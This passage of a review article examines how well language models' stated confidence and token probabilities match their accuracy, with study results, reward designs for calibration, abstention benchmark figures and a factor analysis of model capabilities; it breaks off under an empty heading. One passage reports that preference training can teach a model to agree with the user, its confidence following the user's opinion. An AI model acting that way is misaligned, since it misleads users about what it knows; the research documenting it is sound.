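Regression to the mean can also produce a hard-easy effect that isn't real. If a researcher sorts questions into hard and easy by whether the model got them right, some questions land in the hard group through bad luck, and the model's confidence in them will look too high. LifeEval avoids this because life tables fix the difficulty of each question before any model answers it, and its models really do adjust their confidence too little for difficulty. Michael and colleagues add that noise isn't the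 only cause, because a model may also lack relevant knowledge with no sign that it is missing.

Some psychologists explain human overconfidence by motives, such as wanting to think well of oneself. The formula explains it without such a motive, and works the same way for people and models. Preference training could still raise the confidence numbers, as Michael and colleagues also suggest.

Even a model that lowers its confidence on hard questions may not be judging its own abilities. On the logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 70B stated 90% confidence and solved 38%, while o3 stated 82% and solved 97%, so choosing the more confident model would have meant choosing the less accurate one. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) analysed yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 frontier models on six benchmarks and found no signs that the models were judging their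 own individual abilities. This is a warning against using stated confidence to decide which model should handle a question.

### Stated numbers and token probabilities for the same answers

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared stated and token-probability confidence for the same answers from small open models. They ran each model on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, with five versions of the prompt. They measured token probability by having the model produce a single token and recording the probabilities of the answer letters. In a separate request, they asked the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

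The hardest benchmark was MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. All five of the main models stated far too much confidence on it:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

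The models' stated confidence must have averaged roughly 85% to 98% on questions they got wrong at least 70% of the time. Llama's token probabilities were off by less than nine points on the same questions. Llama was spreading its probability over several options while stating near-certainty in its text. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal didn't change the direction of the result for any model.

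On the four easier benchmarks, the difference was usually close to zero or slightly in favour of the stated numbers. This is another form of the hard-easy effect, because stated confidence that stays high does little harm when most answers are right.

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) tested seven open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, including newer ones such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*. In their preliminary experiments, confidence from the logits was consistently better calibrated than stated confidence. Their scoring somewhat exaggerated the difference, because they counted any response without both a readable answer and a readable confidence number as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence. If a tenth of the responses were unreadable, this rule alone could add 0.1 to the calibration error.

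Token probability is better calibrated than stated confidence, but it can still be poorly calibrated. On AmbigQA, a set of open questions, some with several readings, the largest of the seven models matched the reference answer 42.6% of the time. The calibration error of its length-normalised token probability was 0.543, which is the error an average confidence of about 97% would produce. Some of the unmatched answers were probably right but worded differently, so the real error is likely to be smaller.

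Other researchers found stated confidence to be as good or better. Michael and colleagues compared the two measures for GPT-4o and the two Llama models, whose token probabilities they could get, and stated confidence was slightly better calibrated in most cases. But the models wrote out some reasoning before answering. Once that text contains "therefore the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to come next, however good or bad the reasoning is. The token probability then measures little more than whether the model will repeat the answer it has already written. Michael and colleagues point this out and don't treat the comparison as fair.

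Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, used tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They averaged the results of Qwen3-32B over four sets of examples:

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.235 | 0.661 | 0.713 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.283 | 0.623 | 0.723 |
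| Stated digits weighted by their probabilities | 0.234 | 0.670 | 0.736 |
| Random numbers | 0.223 | 0.482 | 0.652 |

AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are progressively discarded, from none to all. Stated confidence did better than token probability on ECE and AUROC, but slightly worse on AUARC. Random numbers had the lowest ECE of the four methods in the table, even though they separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

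Stated confidence did worse on AUARC because the model used so few different numbers. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B stated only eight values, and more than half of its answers were given exactly 95%. Using one of the eight values as a cutoff removed 23.6% of the answers and left 97.9% accuracy. Reaching 98% required raising the cutoff to the next value, which removed 39.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's numbers were clustered in the same way, and 91% of the chat models' numbers on LifeEval were multiples of five.

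With so few values, the ranking of methods can depend on how a researcher draws the curve. A straight line between two cut-offs that are far apart gives the method credit for cut-offs that don't exist, so Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps instead. Agreement among four sampled answers ranked first of five methods with straight lines (0.808) and last with steps (0.683).

They also found a way to combine the two kinds of confidence. When a model writes "95", it gives some probability to other digits in each position. Their method takes the average over those digits:

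$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

Suppose the tens digit has a 70% probability of being 9 and a 30% probability of being 8, and the units digit has a 60% probability of being 5 and a 40% probability of being 0. The tens contribute 87 and the units 3, so the confidence is 90%. This method can distinguish two answers for which the model prints "95%" if their digit probabilities differ. On the film reviews, it reached 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the answers. It hardly improved the ECE, so it helps with ranking the answers rather than with matching confidence to accuracy.

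These studies disagree less than they appear to. Token probabilities were clearly better calibrated when the model answered a hard multiple-choice question directly. They lost that advantage when the questions were easy or the model had already written out its answer. Nobody has varied difficulty, written reasoning and model size separately in one experiment, so it is uncertain how much each matters.

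Small choices in the measurement can matter as much as the choice between stated and token-probability confidence. Suppose the probability of the next token is 6% for A, 2% for B and 92% for ordinary words such as "The". The confidence in A is 6% if researchers use the raw probability and 75% if they divide it by the total for the answer letters. Researchers publish both as token-probability calibration. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice changed the ECE by 0.149 on average, and from 0.891 to 0.066 in the most extreme case.

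Scoring errors can also look like overconfidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. When they asked the models to reason first but scored only the first character of each response, average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, because most responses began with a word instead of a letter. After they had the models add a final letter to the same responses, accuracy was 80.8%. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence number for only 0.2% of the film reviews, so ignoring the unreadable responses would leave a single answer for calculating calibration.

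### Memory, reasoning and supplied evidence

Two models with equal scores, like models A and B, may have got them from different sources, and the source could also affect how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (ICML 2026) tests this by changing where competence comes from. Its settings include smaller models, partly degraded memory, reasoning cut short, weights stored with less precision, and answering from evidence in the prompt.

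The study reports that confidence often did not fall along with accuracy, as it would if it simply followed ability. In some narrow ranges, a model had lost much of its ability but kept its high confidence. Models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in calibration, depending on how they reached that accuracy. Partial or outdated memory led to much stronger overconfidence than either complete ignorance or answering from supplied evidence.

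Suppose a model learned the names of the leaders of 100 countries from its training text, and 20 of them have since left office. It gives each name a probability of 95%, because the text it learned from was consistent, but only 80 of the names are still correct. Nothing in its weights distinguishes the 20 outdated names from the other 80. If it had never read about those 20 countries, it would spread its probability over many names, and its confidence would be low. If the prompt contained a recent news article about each country, it could copy the right name.

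This fits Fang and Tang's finding that more accurate models gave the same wrong answer every time on more questions. LifeEval gives less clear support. The Llama models most often showed weak signs of knowing the life tables, which might count as partial memory, and their ECEs were 0.185 and 0.142. But Haiku 3 showed almost no sign of knowing them and did worse than either. Deliberately degrading a model's memory may also have different effects from the gaps that ordinary training leaves, so the size of the effect in everyday use is uncertain.

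If the finding holds, a single calibration figure for a model can mislead. A company might test a model on questions about documents in the prompt, find it well calibrated, and then deploy it where it has to answer from memory. The model could be just as accurate there but much more overconfident.

### Frontier models in late 2026

The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in these comparisons. The most useful current figures for them are about abstention, or declining to answer when the model doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson and three colleagues, introduced a factual test that penalises wrong guesses and covers six areas, including law, health and software engineering. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs it and publishes two main figures. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining.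 The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't get right.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. These figures are enough to work out the rest for two of the models, with some rounding:

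| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partial or no answer | 37% | 10% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Score if a wrong answer cost 3 points | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 is more competent than Gemini 4 Carbon. But when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Earlier in 2026, *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, noted the same pattern in Claude Fable 5, which ranked first for accuracy and 15th for avoiding wrong answers.

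Any model can get a hallucination rate close to zero by declining almost every question, so a low rate isn't a sign of ability either. The lowest rate in the October version is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model. Its net score is outside the top three and so can't be above 46, which means it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In the September results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model "least likely to hallucinate", which confuses the net score with the rate.

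Training on the published questions doesn't seem to have inflated these scores. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points.

Abstention has improved quickly. The launch article from Artificial Analysis (2025) gave the lowest hallucination rate as 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than three times as high. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best had 13. Artificial Analysis reported that the best score had risen to 33 by March 2026 and to 44 by September, for GPT-6 Astra. It also reported that in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a net score of only 20, so it must have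 answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly.

The gain from 44 to 54 is harder to interpret, because the October version left out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on it, which would make the gain larger than ten points, though Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46.

Given these results, older measurements of overconfidence are a poor guide to current frontier models. Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models of late 2025 scored below zero on SimpleQA when a wrong answer cost 3 points. Under the same penalty, Gemini 4 Carbon would score far above zero on AA-Omniscience and Fable 5.1 just above it, though that test uses different questions and the models did not face that penalty when they took it. AA-Omniscience also records only whether a model answers, not how confident it is, so its results can't be used to determine whether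 the nine-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy has closed.

Developers sometimes use "calibrated" more loosely in their documents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report the company published with the model in November. Teams of experts had used the model to plan biological research. The card describes it as very capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. This judgement concerns research ideas, which have no answer key, so it can't be compared with an ECE.

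The patterns in the older studies are more likely to hold than the levels. Stated confidence was still worse than the logits in the 2026 open models that Nikas and colleagues tested, and the hard-easy effect requires only that confidence vary less than accuracy. Both patterns are hard to check in the leading closed models, because outsiders can ask for stated confidence but many commercial services don't return token probabilities. Michael and colleagues couldn't get them for o3, and Merdjanovska and colleagues list Claude among the models for which the token-probability method isn't available.

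## Experiments that change a model's confidence by training

Researchers study reasoning by comparing one model before and after further training, and the same method works for confidence. If training changes the model's confidence but not its accuracy, the two are separable, at least in that model.

It is important to measure both, because overconfidence is average confidence $c$ minus accuracy $a$, and training can change either one:

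$$\Delta(c-a) = \Delta c - \Delta a$$

Suppose a model states 80% confidence and gets 60% of its answers right. If training raises its accuracy to 70%, its overconfidence falls from 20 percentage points to 10, even if it still states 80% every time. The model has become more competent, but it is no better at judging its answers.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the chart that Kalai and colleagues cite, in which GPT-4 is well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards. OpenAI recorded the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D on part of MMLU, and plotted them against how often those options were right.

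Post-training hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy on a separate set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice questions, and the post-trained model 74.0%. We can't compare the changes in calibration and accuracy exactly, because OpenAI measured them on different questions and gave no ECE for either version. It also didn't test the stages of post-training separately, so we can't tell which of them made calibration worse.

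### How a reward can distort token probabilities

Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and on questions like this A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If it samples its answers, it will be right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of attempts, but if it always answered A, it would be right in 60%. Rewarding right answers therefore trains the model to move all the probability to A. After enough training, it gives A nearly 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

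A tester who always takes the model's most probable answer would see no change in accuracy. Preference training, which GPT-4 went through, can have the same effect if raters prefer A more often than B.

Some of this distortion is easy to undo. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues found that models were badly calibrated after preference training, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. If training had sharpened the 60% and 40% above to 73% and 27%, that temperature would bring them back to 60% and 40%. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that changing the temperature can't correct.

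*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists possible causes other than grading that rewards guessing. Models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when the chat shows it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. Preference training can also teach a model to agree with the user, so that its confidence follows the user's opinion.

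Newer experiments show that reinforcement learning can make one measure of confidence worse and another better. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. One copy learned from a stronger model's correct solutions and another from right-or-wrong rewards. The third learned by distillation, in which the stronger model's probabilities corrected each token of the copy's own attempts. The paper measured confidence by how concentrated the model's probability was on its top choice for the next token.

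| Model | Accuracy, majority vote | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.2% | 0.594 | 46.4% |
| Stronger model's solutions | 59.8% | 0.526 | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 0.320 | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 58.5% | 0.644 | 53.5% |

The three trained copies scored within 2.4 points of each other on majority vote, but their confidence was useful at different stages. Before any reasoning, the distilled copy's confidence best predicted which problems it would solve. After reasoning, only the reinforcement-learning copy clearly gained from discarding its less confident solutions.

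An AUROC of 0.320 is worse than chance, which means the copy trained by reinforcement learning was usually more confident before problems it went on to fail than before those it solved. Its confidence can still help predict whether it will be correct. On MATH-500, the largest of the four tests, its AUROC was 0.255, so reversing its confidence scores would give 0.745, slightly better than the distilled copy's 0.734. But this confidence is measured at the first token of the response, and a model can be very sure how to begin without being sure of the answer.

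### A reward for stating the true probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the usual right-or-wrong reward so that it also depends on the confidence that the model states. If the model states confidence $q$, and $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = o - (q-o)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

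$$\begin{aligned} E[R] &= p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] \\ &= p^2 - (q-p)^2 \end{aligned}$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, about 0.43 for stating 95% and 0.40 for stating 100%. When $q = p$, the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

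The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier term alone, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct and 70% stated confidence would score −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues also show that some other penalties for inaccurate confidence don't work even with the correctness term. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and 50% stated confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would still score better.

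They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the necessary paragraphs from the prompt, each for a third of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They then tested it on HotPotQA and six other datasets, which included trivia, science and mathematics questions.

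| Model | Accuracy, HotPotQA | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary rewards | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary rewards, separate judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

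The judge in the third row is a second copy of the base model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

After training with ordinary rewards, the model was almost certainly stating about 100% confidence for nearly everything. A model that states 100% every time has a Brier score and an ECE equal to its error rate, and this model's ECE matched its error rate on both HotPotQA (37%) and the other sets (46%). So its ECE on HotPotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 only because it got more answers right. On the other sets its accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence made the ECE worse.

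Compared with ordinary rewards, the calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotPotQA by 0.9 points and cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. Much of that improvement comes from lower overall confidence. A model with 62.1% accuracy that always stated 62.1% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.235, and the trained model got 0.21. The remaining gain comes from stating higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

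On unfamiliar questions, the model's AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.68, while its ECE rose to 0.21. It could still rank its answers about as well, but its confidence no longer matched its accuracy. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar questions is often still high.

They also trained the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence, but the calibration reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis did. On HotPotQA, asking the model trained with ordinary rewards to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 without writing one.

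A second experiment, on mathematics problems, gave a similar result. Ordinary rewards gave 72.9% accuracy and an ECE of 0.26, and the calibration reward gave 72.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.10. A version first trained on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis had an even lower ECE, 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

### Matching the number to the model's own consistency

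A model's stated confidence can also be meant to match how consistently the model gives the same answer. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) call this match faithful calibration in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. If a model gives one answer in 60% of its samples, a stated confidence of 60% in that answer is faithful, whether or not the answer is right.

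Their training rewards faithful numbers together with right answers, factual calibration and the correct format. It then adds a step in which the model predicts what share of its own confidence numbers are faithful. If the prediction is $F_{\text{pred}}$ and the true share is $F_{\text{true}}$, the accuracy of the prediction is

$$Z = 1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{true}})^2$$

When a response is more faithful than the average of the model's attempts at a question, the training program multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by $1+Z$. If 80% of the numbers in a response are faithful, the multiplier is 2 when the model predicted 80% and 1.64 when it predicted 20%. Responses that the model judged accurately therefore change the weights more.

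Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten sets. The faithfulness score below runs from 0 to 1, and the Brier score compares the model's consistency with whether its answers were right. Ordinary reinforcement learning here means the same rewards without the multiplier.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
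| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | None added | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | With metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The largest gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was 63%, on Qwen. On Llama the gain was 9%, and the Brier score was worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning. So the feedback helped Llama report its consistency, but that consistency became a poorer guide to whether its answers were right. Two earlier methods, a special prompt and fine-tuning on hedged sentences, reached faithfulness scores of only 0.63 to 0.67 on these models, and the fine-tuning cut Qwen's accuracy to 38%.

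The choice of training questions also mattered. Liu and colleagues had picked the 2,000 questions on which the model gave its highest and lowest ratings of how well its words matched its confidence. With randomly chosen questions instead, Qwen's Brier score was slightly better, at 0.18, but it lost more than half its accuracy, which fell to 23%. Comparing the two models on calibration alone would therefore favor the less accurate one.

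### A preregistered failure and its rescue

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence, using ordinary fine-tuning examples. He published his plan and success criteria before collecting any evaluation data. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers to each question set the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

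Under the plan, the model trained only on questions it usually got right, so that it wouldn't train on wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. The AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the method failed by the plan's criteria.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was unplanned, and the AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. In a control that assigned the same targets to questions at random, the AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching targets to questions and not just on practice in writing a percentage.

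The trained model stated only two confidence levels, 5% and 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave 5% and on 77.1% of those it gave 95%, which makes its ECE about 0.18. Its accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost the same drop as in the failed version, so training on wrong answers probably didn't cause the drop. But the drop means that the training changed the model's answers as well as its confidence in them, so the result doesn't show a change in confidence at fixed competence.

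The title also calls the target "self-consistency", but the target is the number of right answers, which requires an answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent but get a target of 5%. Cacioli reports that the count itself has an AUROC of 0.999, but a score that high is nearly guaranteed when the model gets most questions always right or always wrong.

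Cacioli also found that accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4% after the training, which used trivia and no MMLU questions. A gain that large from trivia is surprising, and he treats it as unconfirmed. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format that needed a different program to read, and the control model gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions.

### An existing signal or questions that look hard

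All these methods can improve a model's stated confidence in two ways. Training might connect it to something in the network that already tracks whether the answer is right. Or it might teach the model that it usually gets certain kinds of question wrong, such as those about minor football players. Someone who had never seen the model's answers could learn the second skill from a list of which questions it got right and wrong.

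Some evidence suggests that models have a signal of whether their answers are right before they are trained to express confidence. The spread of probabilities over Gemma's first token separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.554 for its stated confidence. In Damani and colleagues' model trained with ordinary rewards, the probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotPotQA, while the stated confidence was no better than chance.

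*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a study for ICML 2026, tests this explanation in Llama-3.1-8B. It compares the confidence the model states with the uncertainty in its probabilities when it answers the same question separately. The two agreed better than chance after pre-training, and better still after instruction tuning and further fine-tuning. In another task, the Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer a question or pass it to someone else. Training on that task also improved the confidence numbers the model stated, although the training examples contained no numbers.

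That transfer suggests that reports and decisions draw on a common signal. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same logic to two tasks, stating a numerical confidence for one question and choosing which of two questions the model is more likely to get right. But a learned sense of which questions look hard would also carry over between two such tasks if the questions were similar. Agreement with the model's own probabilities is better evidence, though question difficulty can also produce it, because hard questions tend to spread the probabilities out.

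*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), which also uses the Delegate Game, statistically controls for surface signs of difficulty. In most cases, the models' decisions to delegate were still more closely related to the spread of their answer probabilities than their stated ratings were. The adjustment covers only the signs of difficulty that the researchers thought to measure.

The separate judge in *Beyond Binary Rewards* gives some evidence for the other explanation. On HotPotQA, it judged another model's answers with an AUROC of 0.66, close to the 0.69 of the model that judged its own. Both could have learned to notice when the prompt lacked a necessary paragraph. On other subjects, the judge's AUROC fell to 0.58, while the self-judging model's was 0.68. Damani and colleagues suggest that using the same weights to answer and judge may help, but that the written analysis or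 the training process could also explain the difference.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question and, in a separate conversation, ask whether it knows the answer. They make many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, then move the model's weights towards those of the copies that score best. A copy gets 1 point for a right answer and 1 point for correctly saying whether it knows. Saying yes therefore gives a higher average score than saying no when the chance of being right is above 50%.

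Training raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's discrimination on trivia from 0.20 to 0.93, measured with a version of d′ for these yes-or-no judgements, where 0 is chance. Its accuracy went from 42.9% to 41.9%, making this one of the clearest cases of a change in self-judgement with almost no change in competence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.94, with twice the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B. The result is less clear for Qwen2.5 3B, because the same training also raised its accuracy from 35.7% to 51.2%.

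Park and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1.5B model on half the questions in a set about events that never happened, and trained its self-judgement on ordinary trivia only. On the invented events, its d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65 while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. Knowledge from pre-training can't explain the rise in d′. A rule that obscure topics are hard would also help little, because all the events are equally fictional. But the model may have recognised the wording of the questions it saw during fine-tuning, without checking whether it could recall the answers.

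Researchers could test whether a model's confidence depends on what it has learned by inventing 1,000 facts, teaching the model 500 of them chosen at random, and asking about all 1,000 in wording it has never seen. The questions wouldn't show which facts had been taught, so anyone judging by the questions alone would get an AUROC of about 0.5. If a model whose confidence was trained only on trivia did much better, its confidence would have to depend on what it had learned. The same test would work for reasoning if the researchers taught the model one of two equally difficult procedures and asked how likely it was to solve problems that needed each.

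## Comparing many models statistically

The training experiments each follow a handful of models, but researchers can also give the same tests to a large group of existing models and see which scores rise and fall together. If the models that know the most also reason best, knowledge and reasoning could be one ability, or two abilities with a common cause. If some models know a lot but reason badly, while others know little but reason well, the two abilities must be at least partly separate.

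### Factor analysis

Psychologists developed the method for human intelligence tests. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain it. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. The average correlation between human tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

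Here are invented scores for four models on two tests of knowledge and two of reasoning:

| Model | History | Medicine | Algebra | Puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 42 | 38 | 32 | 28 | 35 |
| H | 28 | 32 | 38 | 42 | 35 |
| I | 68 | 72 | 58 | 62 | 65 |
| J | 62 | 58 | 72 | 68 | 65 |

Scores on the history and medicine tests have a correlation of 0.97, and so do scores on the algebra and puzzle tests. Each knowledge test has a correlation of about 0.8 with each reasoning test.

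Factor analysis describes each model with fewer numbers than there are tests. Suppose we rescale every test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With one factor, the score of model $i$ on test $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the model's level on the factor, $\lambda_j$ is the test's loading, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever the factor doesn't explain. The loading measures how strongly scores on that test depend on the factor, and the average of the squared loadings is the share of the variation in scores that the factor accounts for. In the table, the factor is each model's average, and it accounts for 89% of the variation. A second factor, the gap between knowledge and reasoning, accounts for another 10%. These figures come from principal component analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures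 the most variation.

One factor explains 89% of these scores, but G and H are still very different models. They have the same average, but G scores ten points higher on knowledge than on reasoning, while H scores ten points lower. The main factor is large because the group contains two weak models and two strong ones, and the gap between weak and strong is three times as wide as the gap between knowledge and reasoning.

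### One factor behind most benchmark scores

The first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), did find separate abilities. It used 29 models and 34 tasks, and identified three factors, which it called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The factors were correlated, and the sample was so small that the factor model fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards.

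Later studies with more models found one dominant factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four of the abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people.

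The four separate abilities did not appear. The planned statistical model gave impossible results (negative variances), and the best replacement had the general factor plus one weaker factor that combined knowledge with reading. The choice of tests was partly responsible, so this is limited evidence that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in language models. HellaSwag, one of the three tests of fluid reasoning, asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. It correlated 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, but 0.86 with a test of miscellaneous knowledge. Ilić and Gignac call their reasoning tests acceptable at best, and leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, which is closer to experience.

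*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) repeated the analysis with 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper treats this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, because ten tests that measure much the same thing give little more information than one.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines how the factor changed over time. Among the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. After Krakauer removed that component, competition mathematics still correlated with GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and school word problems correlated with short programming tasks. MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, belonged to neither pair.

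Krakauer also makes something of the fact that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the method nearly guarantees this. Once we subtract a factor that weights all $K$ tests about equally, the remainders for each model add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be close to

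$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

which is −0.25 for five tests. The two positive pairs are informative, but the negative average is not.

Krakauer divided the models by release date and compared their scores on four benchmarks. The main component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. This may mean that training on checkable rewards has begun to separate reasoning from knowledge, though he acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. Another possible explanation is that most recent models score close to the maximum on the older benchmarks, so the small differences that remain are largely noise and correlate weakly with anything.

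### Size, data and release date

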